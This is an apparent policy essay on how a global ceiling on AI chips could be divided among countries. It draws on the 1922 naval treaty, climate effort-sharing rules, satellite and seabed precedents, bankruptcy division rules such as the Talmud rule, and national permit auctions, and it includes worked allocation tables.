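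The treaty did not limit aircraft. Hughes thought a limit impractical because navies could easily adapt some commercial aircraft. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku later pressed Japan's navy to develop its aviation quickly, and in December 1941 its aircraft attacked battleships that the treaty had counted.

By then Japan had left the system. Its naval leaders resented the limits despite the advantages Katō had won, and its relations with the other powers worsened after it occupied Manchuria in 1931. In November 1934 the Japanese ambassador, Saito Hiroshi, called for a common upper limit for all navies, according to Press Association's *No Ratios*. When he gave formal notice in December, he said Japan would discard half its navy if Britain and the United States accepted the same maximum, Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced* reported. If he meant it, Japan objected more to its rank than to the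 number of its ships. Equal fleets would also have favoured Japan, which had one ocean to defend while its rivals had several.

Hull (1934) replied in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that nations with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments. The two governments never settled that disagreement. Japan's delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

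### From warships to chips

The shift in competition from battleships to cruisers is probably the naval lesson that best applies to AI chips. If a ceiling counted only operations per second, states could compete in memory and in the links between chips. If it exempted chips that can only run finished models, they could compete in those. Better algorithms would also let states do more with a fixed allowance, just as better guns and engines improved a fleet of fixed tonnage.

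The financial motive for limiting battleships applies poorly to AI chips. Battleships earned nothing, so every ship that Japan did not build saved money for schools and railways. An AI chip can earn money for its owner and help a hospital or a factory, so a state that gives one up loses income. Fear of losing control of AI could persuade governments to accept that loss, but a state that did not share the fear would need something else in return, probably something more valuable than Katō's freeze on bases.

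Civil use also makes it harder to decide what to count. The naval treaty banned preparing merchant ships for guns in peacetime, except for stiffening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches. Converting a liner into a warship took shipyard work that other countries might notice, but a data centre can switch from medical research to military planning by loading different software. Negotiators could leave civil chips uncounted, as Hughes did with aircraft, but the limit would then have very little effect. If they counted every chip, a ratio intended to restrain China's army would also restrict its universities and hospitals.

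AI chips also last only several years, whereas the naval treaty normally required a capital ship to serve for 20 years before its owner could replace it. The powers planned to review technical developments after eight years, by which time most of the chips behind an agreed ratio could be obsolete. Japan could build its 315,000 tons in its own shipyards, while China would depend on its main rival for many of the chips in its share.

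Japan's navy turned against a ratio of 60%, whereas the American proposals would leave China with between 10% and 12.5% of America's compute. Under a treaty, that figure would be public in China. Equal votes, like those Scher and colleagues propose, might make the low share easier for Beijing to defend, since China could point to its equal authority over the limits.

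## Shares based on equality, need and development

Most countries own few AI chips and have no great-power rival to keep up with, so a division based on present holdings or the balance of power would leave them very little. They would do better under rules based on what people need or deserve. Philosophers and economists developed such rules for greenhouse gases, where governments similarly have to divide the limited amount that the world can safely emit. Nobody appears to have applied these rules to AI compute in detail. Some carry over fairly well, but at least one could do nearly the opposite of what its designers intended.

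### Equal shares per person

The simplest rule gives each state a share equal to its part of the world's population:

share = own population ÷ world population

Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio said that Brazil has 0.2% of the world's computing power, at a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Brazil has about 2.6% of the world's people, so an equal share per person would be about 13 times its current share.

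Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*, sets out the usual argument for equal emissions, which is that emitting uses up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, and nobody has a stronger claim to that capacity than anyone else. Chips do have owners, but the right to run them under a global limit would be a new right that no company created. If the limit exists for safety, the case for equality is in one respect simpler than it is for carbon, because no country's territory absorbs the risks of AI. Forests and soils do absorb part of the world's emissions, so a heavily forested country might claim a larger share, which is the question Mathie examines.

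Equal shares would be less useful for compute than for carbon, however. Everyone causes emissions by cooking, heating and travelling, so everyone can use a permit to emit. A right to run 10,000 H100s is useful only to a country that also has a large power supply, people to operate the chips and roughly $310 million to buy them. Grigorian's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves governments little money for expensive AI policies. Many shares would therefore go unused unless their holders could sell or lend them.

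Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, makes a more basic objection. He favours equality between people across the world but thinks it should apply to the total of what they have. Someone with fewer emission permits than another person can still be equally well off if they have correspondingly more of other goods. The argument from common resources doesn't change this, because the atmosphere is only one such resource. Caney also lists ocean fish, minerals on the deep seabed, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Someone who believes in sharing these equally should want everyone to have an equal share of their combined value, which does not require an equal share of each.

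He adds that people want emission permits only for what they can do with them. Someone allowed to emit three-quarters of a tonne of carbon dioxide loses nothing that matters compared with someone allowed a full tonne, if more efficient equipment lets them get the same amount of energy.

Both points apply to compute. A patient in Nairobi gains as much from a diagnosis computed in Finland as from one computed in Kenya, and a country with efficient software needs fewer chips for the same work. A government with unreliable clinics might reasonably prefer vaccines to a data centre.

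Caney accepts that a few goods, such as votes, need their own distribution rule. A country cannot justify giving rich citizens fewer votes by pointing to their wealth, because equal votes express equal standing. He doesn't think emissions are comparable, but compute may be more like votes than emissions are. If a large stock of chips gives a government military strength and influence over other countries, extra hospitals will not make up for a lack of chips. But this argument doesn't support shares by population, which would give India and China together over a third of the world's compute. Equal votes on the body that sets the limit would address a concern about power more directly.

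Defenders of equal shares can also argue that negotiators should settle one issue at a time because they will never agree on global justice as a whole. Caney thinks this misjudges how negotiations work. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have refused to discuss emissions separately from development. The agreements to protect the ozone layer combined limits on the gases with money, substitute technologies and the threat of trade restrictions, and the American negotiator Richard Benedick argued that they would have failed otherwise. A treaty on compute would probably also need to offer poor countries more than a share of chips.

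### Moving to equality by a fixed date

Aubrey Meyer, a British climate campaigner, proposed that countries with high emissions keep more than an equal share for a time. Under his scheme, contraction and convergence, the world total shrinks while national shares move towards equality per person. Van den Berg, van Soest and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways*, write the rule as a weighted average:

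share = (1 − w) × present share + w × population share

The weight w rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 in the year of convergence. A state with 20% of the world's chips and 2% of its people would be entitled to 11% halfway through and 2% at the end.

Gradual convergence gives owners time to use up what they have bought and gives latecomers a definite date. This should be easier with chips than with power stations, because chips last only several years. One expert whom van den Berg and colleagues consulted wanted emission shares to converge in 2060, about 40 years ahead, so that recent investments could run their full lifetime. Ten years would probably be enough for AI chips. If negotiators also let the ceiling rise, the leading states might not have to switch off any chips. A state whose share fell by half while the ceiling doubled would keep the same number of chips, and the latecomers'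 gains would all come from new production.

The objection is that latecomers bear the risk of waiting. Greenhouse gases do damage over many decades, so a share that arrives in 2050 is still worth having. In AI, a ten-year lead might decide which countries dominate the industry, and a country still ahead just before the date could leave the treaty. The date is also largely arbitrary. The nine experts who chose a date for emissions split among 2050, 2060, 2075 and 2100.

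### Need and a guaranteed minimum

Equal shares take no account of how much people already have. A rule based on need would give more weight to people in poorer countries:

share = (own population × need weight) ÷ sum of the same product for all states

Each country's population could be weighted by the world's average income divided by the country's own. A person in a country with half the average income would count twice. The best argument for this is that basic needs should come before luxuries. Governments accepted part of this argument in the 1992 climate convention, whose preamble, as Caney notes, refers to the "legitimate priority needs of developing countries".

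Basic need for AI compute is hard to define. People need fuel or a substitute to cook and keep warm, but very few now depend on an AI chip for survival. The countries with the greatest needs are also often the least able to use chips. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme finding that only about 5% of people in many low-income countries use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in high-income ones. Weighting shares toward lower-income countries would therefore assign the most chips per person to places that lack the electricity to run them. Negotiators could measure unmet demand instead, but every government would then have reason to exaggerate its plans.

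A more modest version guarantees a minimum and divides the rest by some other rule:

allowance = minimum + chosen fraction × (ceiling − all minimums)

The political theorist Steve Vanderheiden would divide emissions by first covering everyone's subsistence emissions and then sharing the remainder equally. Caney replies that subsistence needs are unequal, since some people live in colder places or depend on medical equipment, so the same minimum for everyone would leave some people without enough.

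The stronger argument for a minimum share of compute is that a country with some chips of its own could keep its tax office and hospitals running if a foreign supplier cut it off. But if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a right to 50,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the Diffusion Rule's country cap, the minimums would take up 9.65 million, or 56% of Stanford's world total. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have five chips per person. A minimum that depended partly on population would take up much less compute, though very small states would then need a floor large enough to run at least one useful facility.

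### Lower shares for those who gained earlier

Some rules for emissions reduce the shares of countries that emitted a lot in the past. The formula for equal cumulative emissions per person adds a debt or a credit to an equal share:

budget = population share × remaining world budget + (equal share of past emissions − actual past emissions)

A country that emitted more than an equal share in the past has a negative number in the brackets, which can outweigh everything else. The philosopher Peter Singer would leave past emissions out of the calculation. Caney explains that Singer would do this because he thinks governments would find it easier to agree.

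Greenhouse Development Rights, a scheme that Baer and co-authors published in 2008, combines responsibility for past emissions with ability to pay. Each country starts with the emissions it would have produced without any climate policy and then takes on part of the world's required cut:

budget = projected emissions − index × (projected world emissions − world budget)

The index is the country's share of the burden, and it rises with the country's past pollution and income. The aim is to protect poor people's right to reach a decent level of development.

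Van den Berg and colleagues compared these rules using the same world total of about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011 to 2100, which would probably keep warming below 2°C. The United States' budget ranged from 160 billion tonnes under grandfathering to below minus 300 billion under Greenhouse Development Rights. A negative budget means a country would have to remove carbon from the air or pay others to cut their emissions. China and India together received more than 80% of the world total under Greenhouse Development Rights.

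Part of this spread comes from the method. The researchers had no forecast of the index after 2030, so they kept it constant, although rich and poor countries' values would probably move closer together. A second calculation that allowed for this gave the United States a budget of about minus 150 billion tonnes. Counting responsibility from 1990 instead of 1850 would give the United States and the European Union 90 to 100 billion tonnes more each, while China would get 95 billion less and India 35 billion less. Of the experts consulted, four chose 1850, three chose 1990 and two chose 1970. Supporters of a later date argued that people did not previously know about climate change, and that early industry had also produced technologies that raised living standards.

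Historical responsibility is a weaker basis for dividing AI compute than for dividing carbon emissions, because past training uses up none of a future limit. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet and has used up part of what the world can safely emit. A model trained in 2020 may have harmed nobody, and researchers in other countries learned from the methods its developers published. The leading states did create much of the danger that a safety limit would address, and they profited while doing so. That may justify asking them to pay for inspections or for poorer countries' access, but it does not establish a debt that can be measured in chips.

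Counting past compute would add little to what negotiators can learn from present holdings, because compute has grown so fast that most of it is recent.

Greenhouse Development Rights would transfer particularly badly because AI compute is so concentrated. Suppose the world would have 100 million chips without a treaty, the ceiling is 50 million, and the leading state would have had 70 million. If that state's index is one half, it must make half of the total cut, or 25 million chips, and may keep 45 million. That is 90% of the ceiling, compared with 70% under grandfathering. If its index is only a third, its allowance exceeds the whole ceiling, and the other states' allowances add up to less than zero.

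A state generally does better under this formula than under grandfathering when its share of the burden is smaller than its share of the projected total. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy but 72% of AI compute, so an index based mainly on income would favour it heavily. A country projected to have no chips gets none, however poor it is. The formula helps India with carbon because India's projected emissions are large. For compute, negotiators could use the index to decide who pays, but would need a different rule to allocate the chips.

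Any rule that demands large sacrifices from the leading states also faces a political objection. Posner's *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice* defends the view that a climate treaty is feasible only if every state considers itself better off with it than without one. A state that gave up many chips could still consider itself better off under a safety ceiling if its government believed the danger was serious enough.

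### Two precedents for latecomers

States have twice tried to reserve part of a scarce resource for countries that could not yet use it, once with satellite orbits and once with the deep seabed.

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same point on the ground. Satellites that use the same frequencies must keep some distance from one another, so the number of good positions is limited. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, traditionally gave priority to whoever registered a satellite first. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone before they could afford to launch any satellites. The ITU responded with plans that reserved positions in advance. The 1988 plan for communication satellites gave every member state at least one position, with frequencies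 for covering its own territory. The plan applied only to certain frequency bands, and priority still went to the first to register in most of the others.

Many states never launched a satellite to use their reserved position, but the reservation barely limited the early users, because they could expand in the other bands. A compute treaty could similarly set aside perhaps a tenth of the ceiling for latecomers and divide the rest by another rule. Unused rights would also keep the world total lower, which would suit a ceiling meant for safety. But a country that used its reserved share would have to buy new chips every few years, whereas an orbital position does not need replacing.

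The seabed regime required more of the industrial states. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 declared the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, to be the common heritage of mankind. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. A new International Seabed Authority would give the company one site and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Authority's own mining company. To protect countries that mined the same metals on land, the Convention also limited seabed production with a formula tied to growth in demand for nickel. The Authority could require mining companies to sell their technology to its own company on fair commercial terms.

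The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention. The seabed rules were unlikely to work without the countries that had the money and the technology. An agreement in 1994 kept the reserved sites but dropped the production limit and the compulsory transfer of technology. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial states then accepted the Convention, though the United States still did not.

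This history suggests that a world ceiling combined with compulsory transfers would be hard to achieve, because the suppliers of AI chips have at least as much power to refuse as the mining states had. It is weaker evidence against the ceiling itself, because the limit on nickel protected some producers from competition, while a limit on compute might protect everyone from a shared danger. The Pacific island state of Nauru later sponsored a company to explore some of the reserved sites, and a Canadian mining firm now owns that company. Nauru can earn fees this way, but a country that similarly leased its compute share to a foreign cloud company would not necessarily gain any control over AI.

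### What developing countries, China and UN bodies have asked for

In recent appeals, developing countries and their advocates have asked for access and investment rather than a share of a global limit. According to Digital Watch, Steibel said at the 2025 panel, part of a United Nations forum on internet governance, that Brazil did not necessarily need its own capacity and that "the idea is to access". He proposed an AI version of Gavi, the alliance that has pooled money to buy vaccines for poor countries since 2000. One group would raise and account for the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to distribute it. Jason Slater of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization invited participants to join its alliance on AI in manufacturing, which had 140 members.

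Canadian and British development agencies had committed $10 million to a network for more equal access to compute, which would buy only about 320 H100s at Scher and colleagues' price. OpenAI's representative, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf, argued that unequal access was only part of the problem because everyone needed more compute. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view. But the participants were also assuming that the total could keep growing, so a ceiling would change the discussion.

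China has made a similar offer on a larger scale. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that Beijing was courting developing countries with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global AI rules. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said there that governance should not begin with regulation and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. A government with that view could easily see a global limit as freezing its country's position, unless the treaty also guaranteed it a share or access.

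A 2024 policy brief for the G20 from T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks, comes closer to addressing who should control compute. It recommends shared regional facilities, since few countries can afford large investments of their own, and opposes devices that would let one government monitor or switch off another's chips without general agreement. It does not propose national shares either. All this evidence comes from conferences and think tanks, so it does not settle what governments would demand in a negotiation. Governments have had little reason to ask for a share of a global limit, because nobody has offered them one.

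### Sharing access or revenue instead of chips

Giving countries access to compute meets Caney's objection better than giving them chips, because access provides what people want from compute. One data centre could also serve several countries whose demand peaks at different hours. Money would be more flexible than access. If owners paid a fee of $1,000 a year for each H100-equivalent they ran, the present world stock would raise about $17 billion. Divided equally, that is about $2 per person, but Kenya, with over 50 million people, would receive more than $100 million a year and could spend it on computing, teachers or electricity. The fee could probably be higher under a binding ceiling.

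The objection to giving countries access to AI instead of chips is that they remain dependent on whoever has the chips. The Cairo Review compares AI with Starlink, the satellite service that Ukraine's army relies on. Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, has said that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned it off. AI companies can similarly block a country's users without any public government decision, and they often restrict access more than export rules require. Ereli argues that a state that aligns with a great power in return for chips and models solves its immediate problem by becoming more dependent. The comparison with vaccines is also imperfect here, because a vaccinated child stays protected if the donors withdraw, but a hospital loses its AI system as soon as the service stops.

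Better rules could reduce this risk. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, most users could help change the rules, and the people who monitored the resource answered to them. Members of a shared data centre could likewise elect its managers and agree in advance how to ration computing time when demand was high. The host government could still seize the building or cut its power, so members would be safer with sites in several countries.

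Countries also need fewer chips to protect themselves than to compete. Ereli advises states outside the leading group to build facilities for running models and leave training the most advanced ones to others. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's permission. A guaranteed minimum could therefore be just large enough to run published models for essential public services, with shared access or revenue for everything else. The leading states would give up far less than under equal shares per person, and a poor country would still have its own chips if it lost shared access.

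## One ceiling divided by several rules

Different rules for dividing a ceiling give countries very different shares, as an example shows. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which the United States holds 75, China 8, the European Union 5, India 2 and all other countries together 10. States then agree on a ceiling of 60 units, a cut of 40%.

These illustrative numbers are fairly close to Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of present shares. For 2031, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for other countries, which leaves 69% for the United States. On Stanford's estimate of the world stock, one unit would be about 171,000 H100-equivalents. The size of the unit does not affect the results, because all the rules below have what *Historical claims problems* (2025) calls scale invariance, meaning that if the holdings and the ceiling both double,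 every allocation doubles too.

| | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings (units) | 75 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Population (% of world) | 4 | 17 | 6 | 18 | 55 |
| **Shares of a 60-unit ceiling** | | | | | |
| Proportional to holdings | 45 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Equal per person | 2.4 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 33 |
| Halfway between the two | 23.7 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 6 | 19.5 |
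| Equal awards, up to each claim | 35 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Equal losses | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Talmud rule | 47.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |

### Holdings, people and the point halfway

Under the proportional rule, or grandfathering, the United States gets 75 × 0.6 = 45 units. Under equal shares per person, India gets 60 × 0.18 = 10.8 units, more than five times its present holdings, and the United States loses 97% of its compute.

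The halfway rule averages the two results. For the United States, that is (45 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 23.7. This is the midpoint of contraction and convergence. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) uses the same average, which it calls blended allocation, to divide global environmental limits among countries, and notes that such mixtures are common in work on carbon budgets. The two principles need not count equally. In this example, moving 10 percentage points of weight from holdings to population reduces the United States' allocation by about 4.3 units, so negotiators could bargain over the weight much as they would over a tariff.

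Such a compromise might disappoint China. It has 17% of the world's people and only 8% of the compute, yet the halfway rule leaves it with slightly less than it has now, because the ceiling has shrunk. China gains only if population is weighted at about 60% or more. The European Union gets between 3 and 3.6 units at any weight, since its share of the world's people is close to its share of the compute. It has little at stake in the choice of weight and could perhaps mediate.

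*Multiscale Orientation Values* also describes dividing the limit in proportion to economic output, which people defend as a way to keep its total cost low. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would get about 15 units. That is far more than it would get under equal shares per person, but only a third of what it would get under grandfathering.

### Present holdings as claims on an estate

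Economists have a general theory of how to divide a resource among people who are together entitled to more than there is. It began with bankruptcy, as when a man dies owing more than he leaves and a judge has to divide the estate among his creditors. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), O'Neill introduced the formal model in 1982. A claims problem consists of an estate and a list of claims that add up to more than the estate. A solution divides the whole estate, and under the standard rules nobody gets a negative amount or more than they claim.

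*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella that treats the allocation of carbon dioxide emissions as a claims problem. For compute, the estate would be the 60-unit ceiling and the claims would be the 100 units that states now hold.

Using holdings as claims favours the United States before anyone chooses a rule. The other parties claim 25 units in all, so even if their claims are met in full, 35 remain for the United States. India cannot get more than 2, however many people it has. A government that thinks population or need should matter would therefore object to using holdings this way, whatever rule came next.

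The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. Here every party but the United States receives its full claim, so the United States bears the entire cut and gets the remaining 35. The medieval jurist Maimonides adopted this rule for bankruptcies, and it protects small creditors.

Equal losses do the opposite. The cut is 40 units, and each party loses the same amount unless it runs out first. China, the European Union, India and the rest of the world lose all 25 of their units, and the United States loses the other 15. When one party holds three-quarters of the total, an equal loss can leave all the others with nothing, even though the rule sounds even-handed.

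The third rule comes from the Talmud, the ancient compilation of Jewish law, and puzzled scholars for almost two thousand years. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate. If the estate is worth 100, each gets a third. If it is worth 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which is proportional. If it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which looks neither equal nor proportional.

Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found the explanation in another Talmudic case. One person claims a whole garment and another claims half of it. The second person concedes half, so they split only the disputed half equally and end up with three-quarters and one-quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that every bankruptcy has exactly one division in which each pair of creditors shares its combined award by this rule, and that all three of the old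 divisions follow it.

In the compute example, everyone first gets half their claim: 37.5 units for the United States, 4 for China, 2.5 for the European Union, 1 for India and 5 for the rest of the world. That uses 50 units. The last 10 go to the United States, whose unmet claim is by far the largest, and bring its share to 47.5. China and the United States then have 51.5 units between them. China claims only 8 of those, so it concedes 43.5 to the United States. They split the disputed 8 equally, which gives China 4 and the United States 47.5, as the garment case requires.

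Aumann and Maschler reached the rule through game theory. In their game, a group of creditors can count only on what is left after everyone else has been paid in full. The Talmud's numbers match the game's nucleolus, a standard solution that keeps the largest complaint of any group as small as possible. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes a physical version by the political scientist Marek Kaminski, who showed how to build glassware that divides liquid by the same rule.

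Aumann and Maschler also defend the Talmud rule with a claim about psychology. A creditor who gets more than half of what he is owed thinks about what he has lost, while one who gets less than half writes off the debt and is glad of anything he gets. They think it unjust to put some creditors above half and others below. In the compute example, equal awards do this by giving the United States 47% of its claim and everyone else 100%. Equal losses also do it, giving the United States 80% and the rest nothing. The Talmud rule gives the United States 63% and everyone else exactly half, so no country falls below half. Aumann and Maschler take this psychology from Talmudic law, not from experiments, and governments may not think like creditors. India would get 2 units under equal awards and 1 under the Talmud rule, and few Indian officials would find the second result fairer.

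### Merging, splitting and disputed claims

Some of these results depend on who counts as one claimant. Under equal losses, China, the European Union, India and the rest of the world get nothing if they claim separately. If they form a bloc with a single claim of 25, the bloc and the United States each receive 20 units less than they claim. The bloc gets 5, and the United States' allocation falls from 60 to 55.

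Equal awards can reward splitting instead. This makes no difference at a ceiling of 60, because the smaller parties already get all they claim. At a ceiling of 20, India would get its full 2 units and the other four parties 4.5 each. But the "rest of the world" is about 160 states. If each claimed separately and none held much, they would together get all 10 units they claim, and the United States, China and the European Union would drop to about 2.7 each.

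In a Talmudic passage that Aumann and Maschler quote, the two larger creditors join forces, and one tells the smallest, "Your claim is 100, right? Take 50 and go." With an estate of 200, this produces the puzzling division of 50, 75 and 75. With an estate of 100, joining forces would leave the two larger creditors worse off. The smallest would still get 50, so they would get 25 each instead of the 33⅓ they would have got under the Talmud's own division.

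States could try the same thing. The European Union might claim a share as one party or as 27. The Soviet Union had three seats in the United Nations General Assembly, because Ukraine and Belarus counted as separate members.

Under the proportional rule, parties would gain nothing by merging or splitting, because each gets its claim × 60/100, and that fraction depends only on the ceiling and the total of all claims. China and the European Union get 4.8 + 3 = 7.8 units separately and 13 × 0.6 = 7.8 together. *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) reports that Chun in 1988 and de Frutos in 1999 both used this resistance to manipulation to single out the proportional rule. That may be part of why it is the rule people use most in practice, as *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) notes. Equal shares per person resist merging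 and splitting for a similar reason, since a country that splits also divides its population. The uniform national cap in the American Diffusion Rule lacked this protection.

The proportional rule does not protect against a wrong or inflated claim. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* points out that most of the theory takes claims as given, but nobody knows exactly how much compute China has. ChinaTalk made two independent estimates, one from the supply of chips and one from the needs of Chinese AI models, and both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be 16 units instead of 8. The figure includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within a factor of ten.

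If China's claim rose by 8 units to 16 and the others stayed the same, equal awards would give China all 8 more units. The proportional and Talmud rules would each give it about 4 more, and equal losses only half a unit more. Equal awards favor small holders most in this example, but they would also give a small holder the strongest reason to exaggerate its claim.

### Dividing growth instead of a cut

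Now suppose states set the ceiling at 120. Everyone keeps what they have, and states divide only the 20 new units, equally per person. The United States gets 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 and India 20 × 0.18 = 3.6. The totals become 75.8 for the United States, 11.4 for China, 6.2 for the European Union, 5.6 for India and 21 for the rest of the world.

Every party ends up with more than it had, which is impossible under a ceiling of 60. No company has to switch off a data centre, and no government has to tell its voters that it gave chips away. The United States would lose 72.6 units if the whole ceiling of 60 were divided equally per person, but here the same principle leaves it with slightly more than it had.

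The United States might not see it that way. Aumann and Maschler observe that creditors may still regard a payment from the court as a loss, because they compare it with what they lent. American companies would compare their 0.8 units with what they expected to buy. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter, cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States took 60% to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. At 78%, it would have taken 15.6 of the 20 new units without an agreement, so it would be giving up 14.8 units of expected growth, about as much as it loses under equal losses at a ceiling of 60.

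The United States' lead over China would also shrink, from about 9.4 to 1 to 6.6 to 1, which is below the 8 or 9 to 1 that Phillips-Robins and Tan want American export policy to preserve. Officials who care mostly about that ratio would prefer a proportional cut, which leaves it unchanged, even though the cut would take away 30 units that American companies already have. Dividing growth is easier mainly for companies and investors, and for governments that worry more about their economies than about their rivals.

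Timing could remove even this advantage. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would pass 120 units in about eight weeks. If the treaty took a year to come into force, the stock would have reached 330 units, and a ceiling of 120 would require a cut of almost two-thirds. To leave room for growth, states would have to set the ceiling above the stock they expected on the day the treaty took effect, or stop new installations while they negotiated.

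Even with a workable start, this method equalises slowly. The next table extends the example to higher ceilings, where new units are divided per person and the allocation of the original 100 stays the same.

| Ceiling | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (today) | 75 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 75% |
| 120 | 75.8 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 21 | 63% |
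| 200 | 79 | 25 | 11 | 20 | 65 | 39.5% |
| 400 | 87 | 59 | 23 | 56 | 175 | 22% |

The gap between a party's share of compute and its share of population follows a simple formula:

gap = present gap × (present stock ÷ new ceiling)

The American gap is now 75 − 4 = 71 percentage points. It halves each time the ceiling doubles, so it would still be nearly 18 points when the world has four times as much compute. If the ceiling rose by 20 units a year, quadrupling it would take 15 years. The difference in chips per person between the United States and India would never shrink, because both countries would receive the same addition per person every year.

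Raising the ceiling faster would equalize shares sooner but would weaken the ceiling as a safety measure. States that wanted both a tight limit and more equal shares would have to redistribute some of the original 100 units. They could do this as chips wear out, by putting the right to replace them into the common pool. Suppose a fifth of the original chips retired in the first year and states divided those 20 units, along with the 20 new ones, in proportion to population. The United States would have 61.6 units instead of 75.8, and India 8.8 instead of 5.6. Nobody would have to switch off a working chip, but the American total would fall, which brings back the political difficulty of a cut. Redistribution would probably also start more slowly than in this example, because most chips in use are less than a year old.

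### The same division with ownership counted

All these results assume that compute counts towards the country where it stands. Suppose instead that it counts towards the owner's country and that American companies own all 10 units in the rest of the world. The United States then holds 85 units and the rest of the world none. The proportional rule with a ceiling of 60 gives:

| Holdings counted by | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world |
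|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 45 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Ownership | 51 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

This is an extreme case. If American companies owned only half of those 10 units, the United States would get 48 and the rest of the world 3. Better ownership data would narrow the range but would not show who benefits from the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models.

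Equal shares per person would not change, because they depend on population and not on who owns the data centres. If states divided only growth, the rest of the world would still get its 11 new units. Counting by ownership hurts host countries most when shares depend entirely on present holdings. If a treaty set shares this way but counted later use by location, the rest of the world would have 10 units running on its territory and no permission to run any of them.

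## Passing national shares on to firms: permits, auctions and trade

A country that received a share of a global limit would still have to decide which companies could use it. If India's share were 100,000 H100-equivalents and companies there wanted to run 300,000, the government would have to refuse two-thirds of that demand. If the right to run one H100-equivalent for a year then sold for $5,000, India's share would be worth $500 million a year, and that value would go to whoever received the rights first.

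### Who gains from the scarcity

The government could give the rights to companies as free compute permits, sell them at auction, or have officials license each buyer.

Free permits would cause the least trouble for companies that already run chips, making them less likely to fight the ceiling. Their customers would still pay more, because a cloud company that uses a free permit gives up the $5,000 it could have earned by selling it, so it will charge as though it had bought the permit. European power companies raised electricity prices in this way after 2005, even though they received most of their carbon permits free. Free permits also favour established companies over new ones. *Distribution through Repeated Market with Buying Rights* (2025) notes that when regulators gave tradable rights directly to firms, the results included misallocation and barriers to entry, and that newer designs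 use auctions.

An auction gives the $500 million to the government. A start-up can bid on the same terms as an established company, though it may not have the money. A university hospital probably won't outbid a cloud company, so the government would have to reserve some permits for public services or give them a budget to buy their own.

With licensing, officials choose the users and can attach conditions, such as security checks or cheap access for researchers. American officials would have filled the Diffusion Rule's country caps this way, licensing one purchase order at a time. The scarcity value goes to the companies that get licences, and a company that expects to gain $50 million from a licence has reason to spend much of that on lobbying. Licensing makes most sense when the danger depends on who has the chips, because an auction sells to the highest bidder, whether that is a hospital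 or an arms manufacturer.

The most prominent auction plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, countries would cap their production of robots and compute. Governments would sell permits to the highest bidder, companies would trade them freely, and the revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did, with no single global regulator. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. They point out that a few owners would still hold the machines. They also think the scheme would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because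 companies have to buy the permit before they build.

The dividend would go to the citizens of the country that sold the permits, so its size would depend on that country's share. At $5,000 each, permits to run the present world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $86 billion a year. If shares followed present holdings, the United States would auction 72% of the permits and collect about $62 billion a year.

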